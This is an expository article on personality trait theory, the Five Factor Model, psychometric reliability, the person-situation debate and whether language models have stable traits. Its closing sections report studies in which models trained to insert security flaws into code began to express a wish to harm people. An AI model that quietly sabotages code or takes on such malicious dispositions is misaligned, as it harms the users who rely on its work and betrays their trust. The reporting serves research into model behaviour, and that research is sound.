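# Personality traits and the Five Factor Model as a way to describe stable dispositions in language models

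## What a personality trait is and what the five factors describe

Trait theory is the branch of psychology that describes people by their lasting tendencies, such as how talkative, tidy or easily worried they are. Its most widely used scheme, the Five Factor Model or Big Five, groups those tendencies under five broad dimensions: openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism. Psychologists developed it by studying people, mostly through questionnaires and ratings by acquaintances. In the 2020s researchers began giving the same questionnaires to large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, and describing the models as more or less agreeable or neurotic. This work involves two questions that are easily confused: whether a language model has stable dispositions at all, and, if it does, whether the dimensions found in people are a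 good way to describe them. Both questions depend on what a trait is.

### Traits and their neighbours

A trait is a relatively lasting tendency to behave, think or feel in a certain way across many situations, and individuals differ in how strongly they have it.

A trait is lasting, whereas a state is how someone is behaving or feeling at one moment. *Paradigm Shift to the Integrative Big-Five Trait Taxonomy* (John, Naumann and Soto, 2008) recounts how the psychologist Warren Norman sorted thousands of words that describe people in 1967. He classed "irascible" as a trait, "furious" as an internal state and "screaming" as an activity, though all three could describe the same person at the same time. Ordinary speakers make a similar distinction. They think of states as brief and externally caused, and they want to see a behaviour more often, and in more kinds of situation, before they attribute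 a trait to someone. Researchers have long disputed how consistently people behave across situations.

A mood is a state that lasts a while. A person high in neuroticism has more bad moods than most people, and the trait is this tendency, whatever mood the person is in today.

Skills and values are harder to distinguish from traits. A skill is what someone can do when trying, and a trait is what they usually do, so a witty person may be quiet at most dinners. But the adjective "intelligent" correlates quite strongly with openness, so the five factors don't exclude ability entirely. A value is something a person considers important, and it may not match their behavior. Someone can value punctuality and still always be late. A personality type is a category. The Myers-Briggs questionnaire, popular in workplaces, sorts people into introverts and extraverts, whereas a trait theorist places everyone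 on a single scale between the two.

The last clause of the definition means that a trait claim compares an individual with others. Costa and McCrae (2019), in *The Five Factor Theory of Personality*, point out that everyone needs oxygen, so we learn nothing about any individual from that need. For the same reason, they regard the question "are people basically selfish?" as meaningless within trait theory. Selfish and altruistic are the ends of a dimension, and people fall at different points along it.

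### A summary or a cause

John and colleagues give the example of someone explaining that Paul goes to a lot of parties because he is extraverted. If "extraverted" only summarises what Paul usually does, the explanation is circular, since it means he goes to parties because he tends to do things like going to parties. If the word instead refers to something inside Paul, not yet identified, that causes his party-going, his talkativeness and his dislike of evenings alone, the explanation is informative and could turn out false.

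Gordon Allport, who did much to establish the study of traits in the 1930s, took the second view and thought of a trait as a neuropsychic structure within the individual. Costa and McCrae hold a strong form of this view. For them a trait lies deeper than behaviour or the habits, plans and skills that lead to behaviour, and neither onlookers nor the person can observe it directly. They accept that a self-report is therefore an inference. Someone who ticks "is talkative" is drawing a conclusion from remembered behaviour and experience, much as a friend would.

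Other psychologists closely associated with the five factors don't share this view. Gerard Saucier and Lewis Goldberg study the vocabulary of personality and leave open what causes traits. Robert Hogan thinks trait words describe a person's reputation, meaning how much status and acceptance others grant them, and that answering a questionnaire is a form of self-presentation. Costa and McCrae consider these positions too cautious, given the accumulated evidence that traits are stable and partly heritable. That evidence makes some inner cause likely, but it doesn't show that each trait word refers to a single cause, since several unrelated mechanisms could each make a person sociable.

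The weaker reading is often enough. An employer who wants to know whether an applicant will turn up on time needs only a good summary of the applicant's past behaviour. The causal reading matters when someone wants to change a person's behaviour, or to predict it in situations unlike any that person has faced before.

### How psychologists arrived at five

The starting point was the lexical hypothesis, the idea that people have coined words for most of the differences between individuals that matter in social life. If so, a dictionary is a rough inventory of traits. In 1936 Allport and Henry Odbert extracted almost 18,000 terms from an unabridged English dictionary that could distinguish one person's behaviour from another's. About 4,500 of them named traits. Raymond Cattell then cut these to 35 variables, mainly because analysing more with the statistical methods of the 1940s was too expensive.

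The statistics in question were factor analysis, a method that explains the correlations among many measures by a few underlying dimensions. It treats a person's rating on one adjective as a weighted sum:

x = λ₁F₁ + λ₂F₂ + … + λ₅F₅ + e

Here x is the rating in standard units, each F is the person's position on one factor, and e is the part of the rating that the factors don't explain. Each adjective has its own weights λ, called loadings, which are the same for everyone. If the factors are uncorrelated, the model implies that you can find the correlation between two adjectives by multiplying their loadings on each factor and adding up the products. In one dataset that John and colleagues report, ten psychologists described each of 280 people. "Talkative" loaded .85 on extraversion and "quiet" loaded −.83, so extraversion alone implies a correlation of about −.71 between them.

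The analyst starts from the observed correlations and looks for loadings that reproduce them. The analyst also chooses which adjectives to include, how many factors to keep, and how to rotate them into an interpretable position. The number five is therefore partly a judgement, and the case for it has to come from replication. The five factors describe how people in a sample differ from one another, so a factor analysis of a population doesn't show that any one person contains five parts.

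Ernest Tupes and Raymond Christal reanalysed eight samples in 1961 and found the same five factors recurring, with no others of consequence. Norman found them again in 1963 and gave them labels close to the modern ones. But all of these studies drew on Cattell's 35 variables, so they shared any mistakes he had made in choosing them. Norman therefore compiled a new, much larger list, and Goldberg, in a study published in 1990, had people rate themselves on 1,710 adjectives from it. He found the same five factors, and they barely changed when he extracted additional ones. Self-ratings and peer ratings on 475 common adjectives also gave almost identical structures. Goldberg had named the factors the "Big Five" in 1981 to convey that each one is very broad.

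Paul Costa and Robert McCrae reached the same five factors through questionnaires. Their inventory first covered neuroticism, extraversion and openness, hence its name, NEO. In 1983 they noticed that these resembled three of the lexical factors and added scales for the other two. McCrae and John (1992), in *An Introduction to the Five-Factor Model and Its Applications*, cite the agreement between adjectives and questionnaires as support for the claim that the model is comprehensive. The two traditions do agree, but they were not wholly independent, because Costa and McCrae had begun with an analysis of Cattell's questionnaire, which descended from his list of words.

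Results vary more in other languages. German clearly reproduces the five factors. In Dutch, the fifth factor is more about unconventionality than intellect, and two Italian teams found different factors despite starting from the same Italian vocabulary. John and colleagues conclude that the five factors broadly replicate, with openness the least secure, and that the evidence from non-Western languages is more complicated. They also note that structures with only two or three factors are often more robust than the five, while some reanalyses suggest a sixth factor, honesty-humility. Costa and McCrae prefer to translate a standard questionnaire and test whether its items group in the same way. They usually do, and ratings by observers reproduced the five factors across 50 cultures. This is good evidence that the five dimensions exist in those places, but weaker evidence that people there would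 have arrived at the same five if they had started from their own words.

### Five domains and thirty facets

John and colleagues describe the two poles of each factor with adjectives that at least nine in ten judges assigned to it. They also list everyday acts that higher scorers among 375 undergraduates reported doing more often or less often. The revised NEO inventory of 1992 divides each broad factor, or domain, into six narrower traits called facets.

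| Domain | High pole | Low pole | Typical acts | Facets |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Openness | imaginative, curious, wide interests | commonplace, narrow interests | learning something simply for the joy of it; arranging a living room in novel ways | fantasy, aesthetics, feelings, actions, ideas, values |
| Conscientiousness | organized, thorough, planful | careless, disorderly | arriving early; checking a paper for typing errors; (low) leaving dirty dishes for days | competence, order, dutifulness, achievement striving, self-discipline, deliberation |
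| Extraversion | talkative, assertive, energetic | quiet, reserved, shy | approaching strangers at a party; (low) keeping quiet when disagreeing | warmth, gregariousness, assertiveness, activity, excitement-seeking, positive emotions |
| Agreeableness | sympathetic, kind, trusting | fault-finding, cold, quarrelsome | lending things to acquaintances; consoling an upset friend | trust, straightforwardness, altruism, compliance, modesty, tender-mindedness |
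| Neuroticism | tense, anxious, moody | stable, calm, contented | getting upset when somebody is angry; (low) taking it easy | anxiety, angry hostility, depression, self-consciousness, impulsiveness, vulnerability |

Some of the factor labels are misleading. Agreeableness has little to do with agreeing. John and colleagues object that the word suggests submissiveness, which is closer to introversion, and that it is too weak for a factor that includes love and compassion. Neuroticism is a dimension of normal personality, not a diagnosis.

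Moving up the hierarchy loses information, just as calling a guppy a "fish" does. An orderly, unambitious person and a messy, driven one can have the same conscientiousness score. A domain score is therefore useful for rough first distinctions but a poor guide to a particular act. Some facets also don't fit neatly within one domain. The NEO inventory puts warmth under extraversion, but in the psychologists' ratings "warm" loaded .82 on agreeableness. Two questionnaires' "extraversion" scores can therefore measure somewhat different mixtures of traits.

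### The taxonomy and the theory

The Five Factor Model is a claim about how traits group together. Someone can accept it without accepting Five-Factor Theory, which McCrae and Costa proposed in 1996 to explain where traits come from and what they do.

The theory divides personality into layers. The bottom layer consists of basic tendencies, which include the traits and have a biological origin. These tendencies interact with the environment to produce "characteristic adaptations", such as habits, attitudes, skills and relationships. Those adaptations, together with the situation, produce behaviour. Costa and McCrae illustrate the sequence with achievement striving, a facet of conscientiousness. The tendency is a strong sense of purpose and high aspirations, the adaptations include leadership skills and long-term plans, and the behaviour is Richard Nixon running for president.

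The theory is contentious because it holds that experience shapes the adaptations but not the traits. In its favour, Costa and McCrae estimate that perhaps four-fifths of the variation between people, after allowing for measurement error, persists across adult life, through marriages, wars and changes of career. However, several studies link trait change to work, migration or divorce. Costa and McCrae reply that these findings conflict (one study found that divorce lowered women's dominance, another that it raised their extraversion, of which dominance is nearly a part) and that almost all of them rely on self-report, so only the self-image may have changed. They have also reworded the theory to allow that outside events can alter traits by changing their biological bases, and they count psychotherapy for depression as an example. This seems a large concession, because any lasting change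 in a person presumably changes the brain, and it is now hard to say what finding would count against the claim.

The taxonomy doesn't depend on any of this, and researchers have applied it to other species. John and colleagues summarise a review of 19 studies covering 12 non-human species, which found reliable individual differences in extraversion and neuroticism even among guppies and octopuses. Agreeableness appeared in most of the species, but not in guppies or octopuses. Chimpanzees were the only non-human species to show systematic differences in conscientiousness.

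### How an inventory turns answers into scores

An inventory is a questionnaire whose items combine into trait scores. The Big Five Inventory, or BFI, has 44 items and takes about five minutes. Each item completes the sentence "I see myself as someone who…", and the respondent rates it from 1 (disagree strongly) to 5 (agree strongly).

Two of its extraversion items illustrate the scoring. "Is outgoing, sociable" is forward-keyed, meaning that agreement indicates more extraversion, so an answer of 4 contributes 4. "Tends to be quiet" is reverse-keyed, meaning that agreement indicates less extraversion, so the scorer subtracts the answer from 6, and an answer of 2 also contributes 4. The extraversion score is the mean of eight such items, five forward-keyed and three reverse-keyed. Mixing the two types partly offsets a tendency to agree with everything, so a respondent who marked 5 throughout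 would score 3.5 on extraversion instead of 5. Interpreting a score also requires a comparison group, because 3.5 may be high in one population and ordinary in another.

The BFI gives only the five domain scores, so researchers who want facet scores need a longer questionnaire. The revised NEO inventory, a commercial product, has 240 items and takes about 45 minutes according to Gosling (2003). The IPIP-NEO is a free counterpart that draws on Goldberg's public International Personality Item Pool. Its full version has 300 items, with ten for each of the thirty facets, or sixty per domain. Respondents rate how accurately short phrases describe them. "Make friends easily" is a forward-keyed item for friendliness, the IPIP-NEO's name for the warmth facet, and "Leave a mess in my room" is a reverse-keyed item for orderliness.

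### Reliability and validity

Reliability is the degree to which a measure gives consistent scores. One way to assess it is to test people twice. Over three months, BFI scores correlate with themselves at .85 on average. The commonest index needs only one sitting. It is Cronbach's alpha, which measures how far the items of a scale rise and fall together:

α = k/(k − 1) × (1 − Σσᵢ²/σₓ²)

In this formula, k is the number of items, σᵢ² is the variance of item i across respondents (after reversing the scores of reverse-keyed items), and σₓ² is the variance of the total score. If the items were unrelated, the variance of the total would equal the sum of the item variances, and alpha would be 0. As the items correlate more strongly, the variance of the total grows relative to that sum, and alpha gets closer to 1.

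When the items have equal variances and an average correlation of r, the formula reduces to α = kr/(1 + (k − 1)r). Nine items with an average correlation of .35 give an alpha of .83, the same as the mean alpha John and colleagues found for the BFI's scales among 829 students. Sixty items with an average correlation of .10 give .87. A long scale can therefore reach a high alpha when its items have little in common, and even a short scale with a high alpha may consistently measure the wrong thing. Alpha also depends on who answered, because the variances are calculated across a group of respondents.

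Validity is the degree to which evidence supports interpreting a test score as a measure of the intended trait. Convergent validity means the score agrees with a different measure of the same trait. For example, people's self-rated extraversion scores on the BFI correlated .67 with ratings by three peers. Discriminant validity means the score does not track other traits. Correlations between self-ratings on one factor and peer ratings on another averaged only .09. Criterion validity means the score predicts something outside the test. For example, students who score high on conscientiousness get better grades.

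### Some vocabulary for language models

A language model is a neural network that takes a stretch of text and computes a probability for every possible next token, which is a word or a piece of one. Software picks a token according to those probabilities, appends it to the text and repeats the process. Developers first train the network to predict the next token in a very large body of text. This produces a base model, which continues whatever text it receives in roughly the same manner. In post-training, developers train the model further on example conversations and on judgements of its answers, until it responds as an assistant with a recognisable manner of its own. Both stages adjust the network's weights, the numbers that determine its output. In ordinary use the weights stay fixed, and the same weights serve many conversations at once.

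A system prompt is a set of instructions that a developer places before the user's first message, for example to be brief or to act as a maths tutor. Researchers call these instructions a persona prompt if they describe a character or trait for the model to adopt. The context window is the maximum amount of text, in tokens, that the model can process at one time. An earlier conversation affects the present one only if software copies part of it, or a summary, into that window.

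Sampling temperature controls how random the choice of each token is. At temperature T, the software raises each token's probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to add up to 1. Suppose a model's answer to a questionnaire item has a 60 per cent probability of being "4", 30 per cent of being "5" and 10 per cent of being "3". At temperature 1, the answers will appear in about those proportions over many repetitions. At 0.5, the proportions become about 78, 20 and 2 per cent. At 0, the software always picks the most probable token, so a researcher would record a 4 every time and would not see that the other two answers had a combined probability of 40 per cent.

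## How far people behave consistently across situations

When we call someone talkative, we predict that over many occasions she will talk more than most people would on the same occasions. She may still be quiet at tonight's dinner, or talk less in a library than in a pub. But the prediction would be false if her talkativeness relative to other people changed at random from one occasion to the next. In the late 1960s, many psychologists came to believe something close to this about traits in general, and the resulting person-situation debate occupied the field for more than two decades.

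### Four meanings of consistency

Psychologists use "consistent" to mean several things, and some of the debate came from confusing them. Suppose three students record how many minutes they talk during an hour at a party and an hour in a seminar, and their figures for each setting don't change from week to week.

| | Party | Seminar | Average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ana | 40 | 20 | 30 |
| Ben | 30 | 10 | 20 |
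| Cara | 20 | 40 | 30 |

All three show stability over time, because in each setting they talk as much this week as they did last week. Ana and Ben also show rank-order consistency across situations, since Ana talks more than Ben in both places. This is what psychologists usually mean by cross-situational consistency, and they measure it by correlating people's behaviour in one situation with their behaviour in another. Ana and Ben don't show consistency of average level, because both talk 20 minutes less in the seminar. Cara's overall average equals Ana's, but she is quiet at parties and talkative in seminars. She has an if-then profile, a stable pattern of behaving differently in different kinds of situation.

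Across the three students, the party and seminar figures correlate −.65. Anyone who knew the students could still predict each one's figure at the next party exactly, but a researcher who saw only the correlation might conclude that they had no stable characteristics.

A trait claim requires stability over time and at least some rank-order consistency, but not a constant level of the behaviour. The personality psychologist David Funder illustrates this in his textbook chapter *The Person-Situation Debate* (W. W. Norton) with a queue at a motor vehicle office. Almost everybody talks less there than at a party, but he expects the most talkative person at the party to be the most talkative in the queue as well. Early evidence on whether people keep their rank in this way was discouraging.

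### The evidence against broad traits

Hugh Hartshorne and Mark May published the best-known early study in 1928. They gave thousands of American schoolchildren opportunities to cheat, lie or steal when the children thought nobody could find out. In one test, they collected a class's exam papers, secretly copied the answers, and handed the papers back for the children to mark themselves. They then compared the marked papers with the copies to find any changed answers. Other tests let children peek during a task they were supposed to do with their eyes shut, or exaggerate their results in an athletic contest.

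Hartshorne and May found that a child who cheated in one setting was only slightly more likely than others to cheat in another, with correlations between different tests averaging about .23. They concluded that honesty was mostly a collection of specific habits, each tied to a particular kind of situation, rather than a general trait.

Walter Mischel reviewed earlier studies in his 1968 book *Personality and Assessment* and argued that the correlation between a trait score and what someone does in a given situation seldom exceeds about .30. Richard Nisbett later raised that limit to .40. The square of a correlation is the proportion of variance two measures share, so a trait score that correlates .30 with a behavior accounts for 9 per cent of the variance between people in that behavior.

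Mischel also found low correlations between behaviour in one situation and behaviour in another. These are harder to dismiss than low correlations between a questionnaire and behaviour, which could just mean that the questionnaire is bad. They suggest that people don't keep their positions relative to one another when the situation changes.

Psychologists who concluded that the situation mainly determines behaviour became known as situationists. Some also argued that everyday judgements of character rest on a systematic mistake, the "fundamental attribution error" of seeing personality as an important influence on what people do.

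### How large a correlation of .40 is

Funder accepts a correlation of .40 for the sake of argument but denies that it is small. If you use a trait score to predict which half of a group someone will fall into, and the two classifications correlate at .40, you will be right 70 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent by guessing. An employer could save money by using such predictions to choose whom to put through an expensive training course. But 70 per cent is a little high for ordinary trait scores. If both measures follow bell curves and correlate at .40, someone above the median on one has about a 63 per cent chance of being above the median on the other.

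Funder also compares traits with situations on the same scale. He and Daniel Ozer took some of the famous experiments that situationists cited and converted their results into correlations. Being in a hurry correlated −.39 with helping a stranger, and the number of other bystanders correlated −.38 with helping. In Stanley Milgram's studies of obedience, in which people followed orders to give what they believed were electric shocks, the victim's isolation correlated .42 with obedience and the closeness of the authority figure .36. A much larger review later found a typical situational effect of .21 in social psychology experiments.

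So it was a mistake to infer from the weak effects of traits that situations must have strong ones. But the comparison doesn't show that traits and situations matter equally in daily life. Experimenters choose how strong to make a manipulation, and each of these figures covers one feature of one situation, whereas people in daily life encounter many features at once.

### Why averages are more predictable than acts

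Seymour Epstein gave a different reply in 1979, based on daily records that people kept of their feelings and behaviour for several weeks. Any two days resembled each other only weakly, but averages became highly predictable as he included more days. Mischel's low correlations mostly concerned single acts, and Epstein argued that a single act, like a single questionnaire item, is too unreliable to judge a trait by.

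Charles Spearman and William Brown had worked out the relevant arithmetic in 1910. Treat each act as the sum of the person's usual tendency and whatever was particular to the occasion. If acts correlate r with one another, the tendency accounts for a share r of the variance in a single act, and the occasion accounts for the remaining 1 − r. Averaging over k acts leaves the variance from the tendency unchanged but divides the variance from the occasions by k, because independent ups and downs partly cancel. The tendency's share of the variance in the average, which is the average's reliability, is therefore

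r / (r + (1 − r)/k) = kr / (1 + (k − 1)r)

If single acts correlate only .15 with each other, the average of twenty acts has a reliability of 20 × .15 / (1 + 19 × .15) = 3/3.85, or about .78. This is the simplified formula for Cronbach's alpha, with acts in place of items. If you observed the same people on another twenty comparable occasions, the new averages would correlate about .78 with the old ones.

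The same assumptions also determine how well an average predicts one further act:

| Acts averaged | Reliability of the average | Correlation of the average with one further act |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | .15 | .15 |
| 5 | .47 | .27 |
| 10 | .64 | .31 |
| 20 | .78 | .34 |
| 50 | .90 | .37 |

If single acts correlate at .15, the average of someone's past acts can't correlate with their next act above about .39, the square root of .15, no matter how many acts are averaged. The average becomes more reliable as acts are added, but the next act still depends mostly on the occasion. Weak correlations between single acts are therefore enough to produce both Mischel's ceiling and Epstein's high correlations.

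This justifies using traits to predict what someone usually does, which Funder thinks is what people normally want to know when they choose a roommate or an employee. Traits are much less useful for predicting whether a witness will lie on a particular afternoon.

The formula also applies to Hartshorne and May's tests of children's honesty. With an average correlation of .23 between tests, a set of nine would have a reliability of .73. A researcher could therefore have ranked the children by honesty fairly dependably from nine tests, though not from one.

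In 1982, Mischel and Philip Peake objected that averaging over days in the same setting shows only that people are stable over time, which Mischel had never denied. They studied 63 students at an American college, recording 19 kinds of conscientious behaviour, such as attending classes and keeping a neat room, each on repeated occasions. When averaged over occasions, each behaviour was fairly stable, with a mean correlation of .65 between one set of occasions and another. But different behaviours still correlated only .13 with one another, so a student who always attended class wasn't much more likely than others to have a neat room.

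One can also average across the 19 behaviours, and by the same formula their total would have a reliability of .74. I think both sides were partly right, so it matters what the total is used for.

 

An overall measure of conscientiousness can identify with some confidence which students are conscientious in general. Direct observation is a better way to judge a specific behavior, such as whether a student keeps a neat room.

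### Fleeson's density distributions

William Fleeson tried to measure directly how much a person's behaviour varies. *Toward a Structure- and Process-Integrated View of Personality* (Fleeson, 2001) reports three experience-sampling studies, in which people describe themselves repeatedly during ordinary life. Several times a day for two to three weeks, participants rated how extraverted, agreeable, conscientious, emotionally stable and intellectual their current behaviour was. Each person's ratings on a trait form a distribution with a centre and a spread. Fleeson proposed describing the person by that whole distribution, which he called a density distribution of states.

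The typical participant regularly showed nearly every level of every trait. *Moving Personality Beyond the Person-Situation Debate* (Fleeson, 2004) uses standard deviations to compare how much one person's behaviour typically varies around that person's own average with how much people's averages differ from one another. The variation within a person was larger. It was also as large as the variation in people's happiness and distress, which almost everyone regards as temporary.

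People's averages, however, changed little from week to week. Fleeson correlated people's average ratings in one week with their averages in another and typically found values of around .9, among the highest correlations in psychology.

*How Is Variety in Daily Life Related to the Expression of Personality States?*, a later study, shows how the two findings fit together. It followed more than 900 people for six days. Differences between people accounted for 16 per cent of the variance in momentary extraversion and 26 per cent in neuroticism and agreeableness, and the rest was within individuals. If the share between people is 20 per cent, ratings from two random moments in the same person's life should correlate about .20. Someone who answers five times a day gives 35 ratings a week. For the average of those ratings, the Spearman-Brown formula predicts a reliability of .90, very close to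 what Fleeson found.

The share of variance that lies between people depends on how much the people in a sample differ and how varied their situations are. *Construal and Contact in Person–Situation Relations* cites earlier estimates of this share that range from 18 to 33 per cent.

Because these are self-ratings, some of the stability could come from how people use the rating scale. Someone who habitually uses the upper end will have a high average every week, whatever they do. Fleeson and Patrick Gallagher later found that trait questionnaires completed separately predict people's average ratings (summarised in *How Stable, Really?*), but the same rating habit could affect both.

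Fleeson also found that some people's behavior consistently varied more than others'. For extraversion, part of the variation depended on the time of day and the number of other people present, and some participants reacted to these cues more strongly than others. At least some of the variation around a person's average is therefore a response to circumstances rather than noise.

### If-then profiles

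Mischel and Yuichi Shoda built their 1995 theory of personality around such responses. They proposed that each person has a stable network of interpretations, expectations, feelings, goals and skills. Different situations activate different parts of the network, so a person's behaviour can change a great deal while the network stays the same. For example, the same expectation of rejection might make someone warm towards friends and hostile towards a partner who arrives home late.

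The main evidence came from a summer camp for children with behavioural difficulties, where Shoda, Mischel and Jack Wright had observers record the children's behaviour over six weeks, along with what had just happened to the child, such as being teased by another child or warned by an adult. The researchers then compared each child's behaviour with what was normal in that situation. Some children were more verbally aggressive than their peers when an adult warned them but less so when another child approached them in a friendly way, while others showed the reverse. When the researchers split the observations into two sets, many children's patterns appeared in both, though some patterns were much less stable than others.

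A simple equation shows how profiles relate to traits. Let the behaviour of person p in situation s on one occasion be

B = M + P + S + PS + E

M is the average over all people and situations. P is how far this person's overall average differs from M, and S is how far the situation shifts everyone's behaviour. PS is the part specific to this person in this situation, and E is the part specific to the occasion. In the earlier example, Cara's general talkativeness and the general effect of parties predict that she will talk for about 33 minutes at a party. She talks for 20, so her PS term there is about −13. A trait score estimates P, and an if-then profile describes the pattern of PS terms. Averaging over many varied situations makes traits measurable by removing most of PS and E, but this also removes the profile.

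A profile of how someone behaves in each kind of situation can show when they become aggressive, information that a trait score loses. But a researcher has to observe each person several times in each kind of situation to build a profile, and can't apply it to a new situation without deciding which of the old ones it resembles. A trait score gives a cruder prediction but can be used in almost any situation.

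Fleeson has since tried to combine the approaches. In *Whole Trait Theory* (2014), he and Jayawickreme keep the density distribution as the descriptive part of a trait and add an explanatory part, made up of the mechanisms that make people react differently to situations.

### Situations that bring out a trait

Trait activation theory starts from the observation that not every situation lets people show a given trait. A person alone in an empty room can't show much agreeableness. Robert Tett and Hal Guterman, who set out the principle in 2000, call a situation relevant to a trait if it contains cues that people high and low in the trait would respond to differently. A colleague in tears is a cue for empathy, and a messy desk is a cue for conscientiousness.

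A situation's relevance to a trait is different from situational strength, which is how clearly the situation indicates what one should do. A red traffic light is relevant to caution, but nearly all drivers stop at one, so stopping reveals little about how cautious a driver is. Traits should show most clearly in situations that contain relevant cues and leave people some choice.

Tett and Guterman tested the idea by asking students to describe themselves on several traits and then say what they would do in a series of written scenarios. Separate judges rated how relevant each scenario was to each trait. The students' trait scores predicted their intentions better in the more relevant scenarios, and their intentions were more consistent across scenarios that were similarly relevant to a trait. The separate ratings are important because the theory could never fail if a situation counted as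 relevant only after the trait had predicted behaviour there. However, the study measured intentions, and people don't always do what they intend to do.

If the theory is right, a low correlation between people's behavior in two situations could mean either that the trait is narrow or absent, or that one of the situations gave nobody a reason to show it.

### What remains in dispute

Fleeson wrote in 2004 that the debate between trait psychologists and situationists was ending because both sides were right. Both had come to accept that traits predict a person's average behaviour over the long run well, but their behaviour at any given moment poorly. Few psychologists now argue that traits don't exist or that people behave in much the same way everywhere.

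Funder is less sure that the argument is over, and he and Fleeson still describe the same evidence differently. Funder expects the most talkative person at a party to be the most talkative elsewhere. Fleeson takes correlations of .3 to .4 to mean that the most talkative people at a party are unlikely to be the most talkative in a seminar. Fleeson is closer to the truth for one party and one seminar, since correlations of that size allow people's rankings to change a lot. Funder's expectation is more plausible for averages over many parties and seminars, but only if behaviour in both settings reflects the same tendency, which Mischel and Peake doubted for their 19 behaviours.

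It is also unclear whether some people are more consistent than others. Daryl Bem and Andrea Allen proposed in 1974 that traits describe some people well and others badly, but direct attempts to replicate their study failed. Fleeson's finding that how much a person's behaviour varies is itself a stable characteristic supports a version of the idea. Consistency may also depend on the kind of behaviour. Funder suggests that expressive behaviour, such as how loudly someone talks or how much they gesture, is more consistent across situations than behaviour aimed at a goal, such as trying to impress someone.

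The causes of stable averages are even more uncertain. Either an inner tendency or a stable life would produce them. Most people have much the same colleagues, family and obligations from one week to the next, and they partly choose these surroundings themselves. So we can't infer from a correlation of .9 between people's averages in two ordinary weeks how much someone's average behavior would change if they took a new job in a different country.

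## What it would mean for a language model to have a trait

When we describe a person's traits, it is usually obvious whose behaviour to average. Ana is the same individual at the party, in the seminar and in a new job abroad. Language models are harder to pick out as individuals. The same weights can run in thousands of conversations at once, under different companies' instructions, and can play a pirate on request. Before asking whether "the model" is agreeable, we have to decide whether we mean the weights, the weights under one company's instructions, a single conversation, or a character being played.

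### What has the trait

A language model's trait could belong to at least five things: the weights alone, the weights together with a system prompt, the assistant character that post-training produces, any other character the model plays, or a single conversation.

Philosophers have mostly discussed the related question of what a user is talking to. Chalmers, in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, argues that it is a virtual entity tied to the thread of a conversation, not the abstract model or the hardware. Keeling and Street (2026), in *Chuck, Wilson and the emergence of artificial minds in human-AI conversations*, also locate it in the conversation. They think a character emerges as user and model each predict what the other will do. Jonathan Birch regards the lasting companion the user seems to be talking to as an illusion, because ten replies in one conversation might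 come from ten copies of a model in ten data centres. Keeling and Street answer that exact copies would preserve the character, and that a character located in the conversation could even survive a switch between different models.

Birch's point matters less for traits, since copies with identical weights have identical dispositions. But a trait has to appear across many situations, and most conversations contain only a few. Anyone who cares whether a chatbot is agreeable wants to know how it will behave in the next conversation, so whatever has the trait must persist beyond the current one.

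### Playing a part

*Role-Play with Large Language Models* (Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds, 2023) describes a chatbot as playing a part. Developers put a short description of a helpful assistant before the conversation, and the model continues the text as such a speaker plausibly would. Unlike an actor who has studied a role, the model doesn't settle on the part in advance.

Shanahan and colleagues illustrate this with the game of twenty questions. Suppose you ask a chatbot to think of an object, question it for a while and then ask for the answer. If you regenerate that last reply, the chatbot will sometimes name a different object that also fits its earlier answers, so it can't have chosen one at the start. They think characters work the same way. At any point, many characters are compatible with the text so far, and each reply narrows the range.

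If a trait is a disposition that stays stable across conversations, consistent answers within one conversation are weak evidence of it. When a model's first answer happens to describe a talkative speaker, its later answers may do the same because the first is now part of the text the model continues. Another conversation could start with a quiet speaker and stay just as consistent. Researchers therefore need to compare conversations that share no earlier answers.

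Shanahan and colleagues were mainly discussing base models, which they say have no authentic voice of their own. Post-training, however, makes one role much more probable than the others. According to *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026), an essay published by the AI company Anthropic, a base model has to learn to simulate the many kinds of people and characters who appear in text in order to predict it well. Post-training then selects and refines one of these personas, which the essay calls the Assistant. Each training example acts as evidence about what sort of character would give the answer it contains.

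This would explain why models trained to insert security flaws into code also began to express a wish to harm people. Someone who quietly sabotages code is more likely than most people to be malicious, so the training made a malicious character more probable. When the researchers changed the training examples so that the user asked for insecure code, the broader effect disappeared. *Story Imprinting* (2026) adds further evidence. After further training on third-person stories about human characters, models showed some of those characters' traits when acting as the Assistant, although the stories gave no direct information about the Assistant.

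It is less clear how far the Assistant can be separated from the weights. Marks and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 the words "Please write me a poem about cats" without the formatting that marks a chat. The model produced what looked like the technical data at the end of a programming notebook instead of a poem, which suggests that the Assistant's manner depends on the chat format. In another test, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had to continue a *user's* message that announced a coin flip, where heads meant a harmless maths task and tails meant helping to poison a city's water. It continued with "heads" 88 per cent of the time and "tails" 1 per cent. Across many versions of the test, the corresponding base model typically gave each outcome a probability of about 50 per cent. So some of the Assistant's preferences also affect text that is supposed to come from the user. Marks and colleagues say they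 are unsure how completely the Assistant explains a chatbot's behaviour.

### Four hard cases

The candidates lead to different conclusions about a model's traits when it runs under two system prompts, when its developer updates it without announcing the change, when it has had no post-training, and when its behavior drifts over a long conversation.

| What has the trait | Two system prompts | Silent update | Base model | Drifting conversation |
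| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Weights | one individual in two settings | a new individual | one individual with no settled manner | the same individual throughout |
| Weights with a system prompt | two individuals | a new individual | no system prompt to include | the same individual throughout |
| Assistant character | one, unless a prompt replaces it | may survive | one possible character among many | may give way |
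| Other played character | one for each character | may survive | as many as the texts call for | may turn into another |
| One conversation | two individuals | may survive if the text carries over | one for each text | one individual that changes |

Suppose a bank's system prompt tells a model to be brief and formal, and a school's tells the same model to encourage its pupils. If the school's version is warmer, we can say either that the same weights behave differently in different settings or that there are two individuals with different traits. Both descriptions are legitimate, but they need different tests. A claim about the weights requires testing the model with a sample of many system prompts, while for a claim about the bank's chatbot, testing it with the bank's prompt is enough.

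When a company silently updates a model, the weights change but the product's name stays the same. If the scores then change, this doesn't show that the old version was unstable, because the new scores come from different weights. Keeling and Street suggest that two sufficiently similar models, such as a large model and a smaller one trained to imitate it, might sustain the same character even if their weights differ. That is possible, but researchers would have to test both versions to find out.

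A base model writes in the voice of whoever is speaking in the text it continues, such as a preacher in a sermon. It can show almost any trait, but this is a skill. A trait is a tendency, and a base model may have little tendency to show any particular trait. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) reports that trait directions, the patterns of internal activity associated with showing a trait, can be extracted early in a base model's training and still alter the finished assistant's behaviour. This suggests that the means of expressing a trait exist before post-training, but it doesn't show how often the base model would express the trait unprompted.

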